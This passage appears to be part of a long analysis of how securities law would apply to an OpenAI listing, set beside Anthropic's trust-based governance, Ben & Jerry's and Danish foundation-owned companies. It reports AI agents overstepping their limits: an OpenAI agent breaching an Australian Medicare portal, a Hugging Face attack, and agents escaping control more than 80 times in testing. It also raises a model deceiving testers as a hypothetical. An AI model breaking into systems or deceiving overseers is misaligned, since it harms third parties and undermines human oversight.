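| | Section 11 of the Securities Act | SEC Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The S-1 | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares, including private ones |
| Does the investor have to prove intent? | No | Yes, or at least recklessness |
| When can silence lead to liability? | When a rule required the fact, or its absence made a statement misleading | When its absence made a statement misleading |
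| Main defendants | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, and the banks | Whoever made the false statement or took part in the fraud |

Under section 11, a company is liable even for an honest mistake, while directors and banks can avoid liability by proving they investigated carefully. If OpenAI sold $80 billion of shares and the price fell by 40 percent when an undisclosed fact came out, investors could claim up to $32 billion. OpenAI could reduce that amount by proving something else caused part of the fall. Predictions are also riskier in an IPO, because the law that protects listed companies' forecasts from many lawsuits does not apply. Altman's predictions about AGI would therefore need careful editing before going into a prospectus.

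Rule 10b-5 already applies to OpenAI, since the company sells shares privately and lets employees sell theirs. A listing would greatly increase the number of people who could sue under the rule.

The Foundation could also be liable for a false S-1. Under section 15 of the Securities Act, anyone who controls a company shares its liability unless they neither knew nor had reason to know the relevant facts. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so investors would probably name it as a defendant. It would have difficulty showing that it didn't know the facts, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A judgment could therefore require a charity to pay investors for a mistake in the company's prospectus.

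### How "safety first" can become a securities claim

Courts usually dismiss suits over vague slogans, since a reasonable investor would not rely on them. A company faces more legal risk when it adds factual claims. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims that safety came first and that its accident rate was better than the industry's. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and the case later settled for $265 million.

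OpenAI could make several kinds of statement about safety, with different legal risks:

- "Safety is our priority" is probably too vague to support a claim by itself.
- "Our safety committee reviews every major model before release" is a factual claim, and one unreviewed model would make it false.
- "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, but under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015) it can mislead if OpenAI leaves out facts that undermine it.
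- "Our agents could gain access to other organizations' systems" is misleading if they have already done so and OpenAI does not mention it.

Describing a problem as a possibility after it has already happened is especially dangerous for OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 over filings that described data problems this way.

Investors can't win a claim over a false statement about safety unless they lost money. If an AI agent harmed strangers but the share price didn't move, shareholders would have nothing to recover.

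### Would the 2026 agent incidents count as material?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In June, the direct cost of the breach was probably immaterial for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The breach became more important after the Hugging Face attack in July, because investors could then ask whether OpenAI could control its agents at all. By September, the three-month silence about the breach was itself a reason for governments to distrust OpenAI as a supplier and consider stricter laws. A reasonable investor would probably have wanted to know about the breach by then.

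A stock listing might not have brought the news out sooner. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. But the rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, and in this case OpenAI's agent broke into someone else's. OpenAI might have mentioned the breach in its next quarterly report, in August, or decided that it was too small to report. If OpenAI had sold shares that month with a prospectus that described such breaches as merely possible, buyers would have had a good claim that it had misled them.

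The Hugging Face attack is an easier case. It led to subpoenas and California's lawsuit, and in August OpenAI said it would slow some training. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could delay products worth billions of dollars.

The hardest question is how to treat many small failures. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehavior, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. Most of the incidents were probably immaterial individually, but together they reveal a lot about whether OpenAI can safely sell agents, an important part of its business. An S-1 that described only one or two might therefore mislead investors.

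### Would a listing make OpenAI more open about danger?

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that a company gains credibility by going public because "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". She is right about money and conflicts of interest. Auditors would check the accounts, and OpenAI would have to disclose its deals with its executives' companies. Because the Foundation owns more than 10 percent of OpenAI's stock, it would have to report its trades in that stock within two business days. The public could then see whether the charity was selling shares to pay for its work or keeping nearly all its wealth in the company it supervises.

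OpenAI publishes many of its reports about dangerous models voluntarily. If it were listed and announced that a new model had deceived its testers, it could expect its shares to fall and lawyers to search its earlier statements for contradictions. Its own lawyers would probably advise it to publish fewer specific reports and longer general warnings. The SEC chairman's complaint about defensive risk factors suggests that many companies already respond to liability this way.

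The threat of lawsuits can also discourage OpenAI from withholding information. Once it tells investors that its safety committee oversees testing, it risks a lawsuit if it hides that nobody told the committee about a serious warning sign. But it could avoid that risk by describing the committee in vaguer terms.

A listing would probably improve public knowledge of OpenAI's finances and governance much more than of its safety record, and it might make safety reporting worse. A separate duty to report serious incidents to a safety regulator would work better, because it would apply whether or not investors cared about them, and OpenAI could not satisfy it with general warnings.

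### Can employees report what OpenAI leaves out?

Employees can tell the SEC about possible violations without going through the company's lawyers. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from obstructing such reports, including through confidentiality agreements, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million.

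In 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. In a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chairman, they alleged that the agreements:

- banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required OpenAI's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
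- made the agreements themselves confidential;
- made employees give up whistleblower payments.

If those allegations are correct, the second term was probably the worst, because an employee would have had to warn OpenAI before reporting the company. The letter asked for enforcement even if OpenAI had already changed the agreements, and the SEC had precedents for such enforcement. In 2015 it penalized the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, although KBR had agreed to fix the wording. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with its clients.

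Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many requests to speak to federal authorities it had received since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He wanted answers within two weeks. In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI employees who report safety failures or legal violations.

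By then OpenAI had stopped using equity to pressure departing staff into signing a release of claims. The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case over the agreements. It may have found no violation, considered the problem solved or had other priorities.

A listing would give staff who raise concerns somewhat more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, while the SEC's program protects only those who go to the SEC. Neither was written for an engineer who simply thinks a model is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of these employees if they warn of catastrophic risks. For lesser dangers, an engineer at a listed OpenAI would be best protected if the company had told investors something about safety that the engineer reasonably believed was false.

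## How have other companies combined a mission with outside shareholders?

Anthropic tried to build a mission into an ordinary company instead of putting a charity in charge of one. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Like OpenAI Group, it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, but unlike OpenAI, it never had charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It listed its shares before OpenAI did, and the buyers got almost no say over who runs it. Outside AI, Unilever accepted limits on its power over Ben & Jerry's when it bought the company in 2000, and charitable foundations have controlled large listed companies in northern Europe for decades.

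### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The programmer Willison (2026) found that later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors have the same balancing duty as OpenAI Group's directors.

In 2023 Anthropic added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the design as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits.

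Anthropic's trust owns one share of Class T stock, which has no economic value. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, in practice four of seven.

The trust can lose that majority if one of its seats is vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, according to a pseudonymous post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

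The trust can choose most directors, but its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through the directors it appoints.

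If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it, or replace directors and hope that the new board overruled management in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could order a halt. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such a release. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

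Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds. The four in office in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, includes two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

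### The founders' single share

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. They hold these votes through a company they own together, Founder LLC, which has the only share of Class F stock. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

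The share has no economic value, and issuing new stock does not dilute its votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these shares give the seven founders roughly 10 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity. If all do so, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

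The seven founders vote the share by majority, so any four of them can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. The founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. If only three remain, two people could apparently direct a majority of the company's votes.

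Once the founders' share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, who has to win several annual elections to replace the whole board. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors, and public shareholders would then have the deciding vote on the rest.

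### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power doesn't expire, but others can change or remove it. Anthropic created the trust with what it calls a "failsafe", which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. They think it explains why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, but also why its trustees may do too little for the mission.

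Outsiders have never been able to assess the failsafe properly because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. The certificate in force before the listing provided no way to override the trustees. According to loops, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

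The listing seems to have changed who can use that power. Anthropic created another class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust.

This resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave and the board gave way. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, so they would not have to threaten anything. They probably understand the technology better than most investors, and many joined because of the mission. But many also own stock, so they could lose a lot of money if the trust slowed the company down. If the trust disagreed with both the founders and the staff, it would be at its weakest when it mattered most.

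### What the prospectus warns about

Anthropic discloses all of this to buyers of Class A shares. The prospectus says that they generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". It calls the structure "novel" on the first page and has a separate group of risk factors on governance. Anthropic also uses an exemption for controlled companies, which lets Daniela Amodei, its president, sit on the committee that nominates directors.

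Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies have needed to give. Mowshowitz read the document closely and was still disappointed. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats making AI do what its developers intend as a fairly routine problem, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

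Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of what its lawyers thought they could defend than of how its founders rank safety and profit. A company has legal reasons not to promise sacrifices it may not make, and a detailed account of the danger would put off buyers.

The financial commitments may influence that ranking more than any warning. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $131 billion on hand. It can delay a product more easily than a company short of cash, but it still needs enormous revenue over the next few years to pay for what it has ordered.

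### What the share price can show

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the base offering, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week they had fallen below $83, according to Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune.

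Anthropic's IPO is evidence against OpenAI's December 2024 argument that investors at this scale wanted a less unusual structure. Anthropic has five classes of stock, a trust that picks most directors, and founders who can outvote everyone else, yet its IPO was the largest on record. But Anthropic had no limit on profits. This fits OpenAI's experience in 2025, when investors accepted the nonprofit's control once OpenAI planned to remove its profit caps.

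The price is much weaker evidence of how investors value the governance. To measure that, one would have to compare Anthropic with an identical company whose shareholders elect the board. The nearest substitute would be to compare two classes of Anthropic's own stock. Class N, which Amazon and Google hold, has the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes. It generally converts to Class A when its holder sells to an unrelated buyer, so it has no market price of its own. Even if it did, the difference in price between the two classes would probably be tiny, because a Class A vote decides almost nothing while the founders' share exists.

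The trading after the IPO is a further reason for caution. The shares rose by at least 45 percent in little more than a week, while the trust's powers did not change. The base offering was also only about 5 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price of all the shares.

The returns of companies with unequal voting rights are weak evidence of how shareholders would fare in a company that might give up profit for a mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes mainly when investors are already eager to buy, so the stronger companies are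 more likely to have them. Most of those founders also wanted control to build a profitable business.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

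Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the number of signatures does not measure support for any single complaint. Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence for the accusation of racing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

The organizers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Because the commitment was in a company policy rather than the certificate of incorporation, Anthropic could withdraw it without asking shareholders. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival has the same weakness.

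Anthropic says in its prospectus that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. The company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will not slow its development alone. It was somewhat more open that November, when it told Axios that it may slow down or hold back models.

The argument about the industry is strong, but it makes the promise to protect humanity depend on what competitors do, and investors have no reason to object to it. A trust with power over the board was supposed to help in this situation, because its trustees do not gain if the company wins the race. There is no public record of what the trustees thought of the February change.

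### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Ben & Jerry's was known for progressive politics, and its supporters did not trust a company answerable to investors to preserve those politics. Unilever therefore agreed to give Ben & Jerry's a separate board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, those directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finances.

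Unilever and the board of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors thought that selling the ice cream in the territories Israel controls was inconsistent with Ben & Jerry's social mission.

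In response, customers boycotted the other brands of Ben & Jerry's parent company, Unilever. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. In 2022, before the license ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the rights to keep selling Ben & Jerry's permanently. Ben & Jerry's directors sued that July to stop the deal. In August a federal judge refused to block it, and the parties settled in December.

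Ben & Jerry's took Unilever back to court in 2024, accusing it of preventing the company from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. Unilever answered that Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, had become recklessly focused on the conflict. The dispute led to three legal proceedings between the directors and Unilever, one of which was unfinished in May 2026, and to others in the United States and Israel. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, so the Ben & Jerry's board can no longer damage the rest of Unilever's business.

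Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales they considered wrong, but their decision led to those sales continuing indefinitely. Fried and Reiter count this as a complete failure. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

The outcome for the mission is hard to dispute. It is less certain how much the boycott cost investors, because Unilever had other troubles at the time that could also have lowered its share price. Its shares fell sharply in January 2022, for instance, after its attempt to buy the drug maker GSK's consumer health business became public.

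### How much can one ice cream brand prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic) where people who choose their own successors can override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. They predict that few companies will choose this arrangement unless investors can end it. But the two failures they describe had different causes.

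Ben & Jerry's directors had too little power to carry out their decision. They could announce that a license would end, but Unilever controlled the business and found another way to supply the market. OpenAI's Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group, so management could not bypass it as easily. In that respect, the case is a reason to give a mission's guardians either real control or none. Fried and Reiter draw a somewhat different lesson.

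Ben & Jerry's was also an unusual case because it was a small part of Unilever, and its board could upset customers of dozens of unrelated Unilever brands. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company. Their investors choose to buy into the company that has the mission, and they can read the terms before they invest.

One part of this history does apply to OpenAI. The arrangement looked successful for two decades because outsiders could not see the conflicts, and then it broke over a single issue on which the two sides could not compromise. The OpenAI Foundation may not have faced such an issue yet.

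### Companies controlled by foundations

Companies controlled by foundations are a much larger set of cases. Founders of successful companies, particularly in Denmark, have often given a controlling stake to a foundation, which usually has to preserve the company and spend the dividends on research or charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and other investors own the rest, but the foundation controls about 77 percent of the votes.

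*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other owners. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. Earlier studies had found that such companies were on average about as profitable as those with ordinary investors, which surprised many economists.

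Part of the survival result follows almost automatically from the legal form. Many companies disappear because somebody buys them, and a foundation that has to keep its company will refuse to sell. Research spending is even harder to compare. Foundations control Novo Nordisk, Lundbeck and LEO Pharma, but a drug company has to spend heavily on research whoever owns it.

Selection bias affects all of these comparisons because founders set up foundations after their companies have done well. Researchers can compare companies of the same size and industry, but they can't easily measure the founder's talent or the company's strength at the time of the gift. The studies are therefore good evidence that a company can prosper for decades without investors in control, but weaker evidence that foundation control made it prosper.

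*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) avoided some of this problem by comparing foundations with each other. It studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from the company's. Companies performed better financially where the separation was greater. This is a correlation, and it doesn't cover charitable results. Still, it is awkward for OpenAI, which defends the large overlap between its two boards.

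Foundations can also make a change of leadership last. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with Novo Nordisk's board over how quickly to renew the board. The company's chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over the board. No employee revolt reversed the decision. But the foundation wanted the company to compete better, which most shareholders wanted too. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey from their group because the missions of the bodies that control them fit well with investors' interests. The companies behind Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia avoid conflict between their missions and outside investors by having no such investors.

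An AI company with a safety mission has neither advantage. It needs investors, and its mission may one day require it to give up a very profitable product.

| | Who appoints directors | Who can change the rules | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The Foundation appoints all of them; a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third in a year | Changes to the mission need the Foundation's consent and notice to California's attorney general | Attorneys general, over the Foundation's conduct; the Foundation; holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth after a listing if that is less |
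| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | The founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust | Holders of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less; no attorney general supervises it as a charity |
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | The independent directors chose their own successors | Unilever and the independent board, by agreement | Unilever and the board, over the terms of the 2000 deal |
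| Novo Nordisk | Shareholders, with the foundation holding most of the votes | The same shareholders; Danish authorities must approve changes to the foundation's own charter | Shareholders; the Danish state supervises the foundation |
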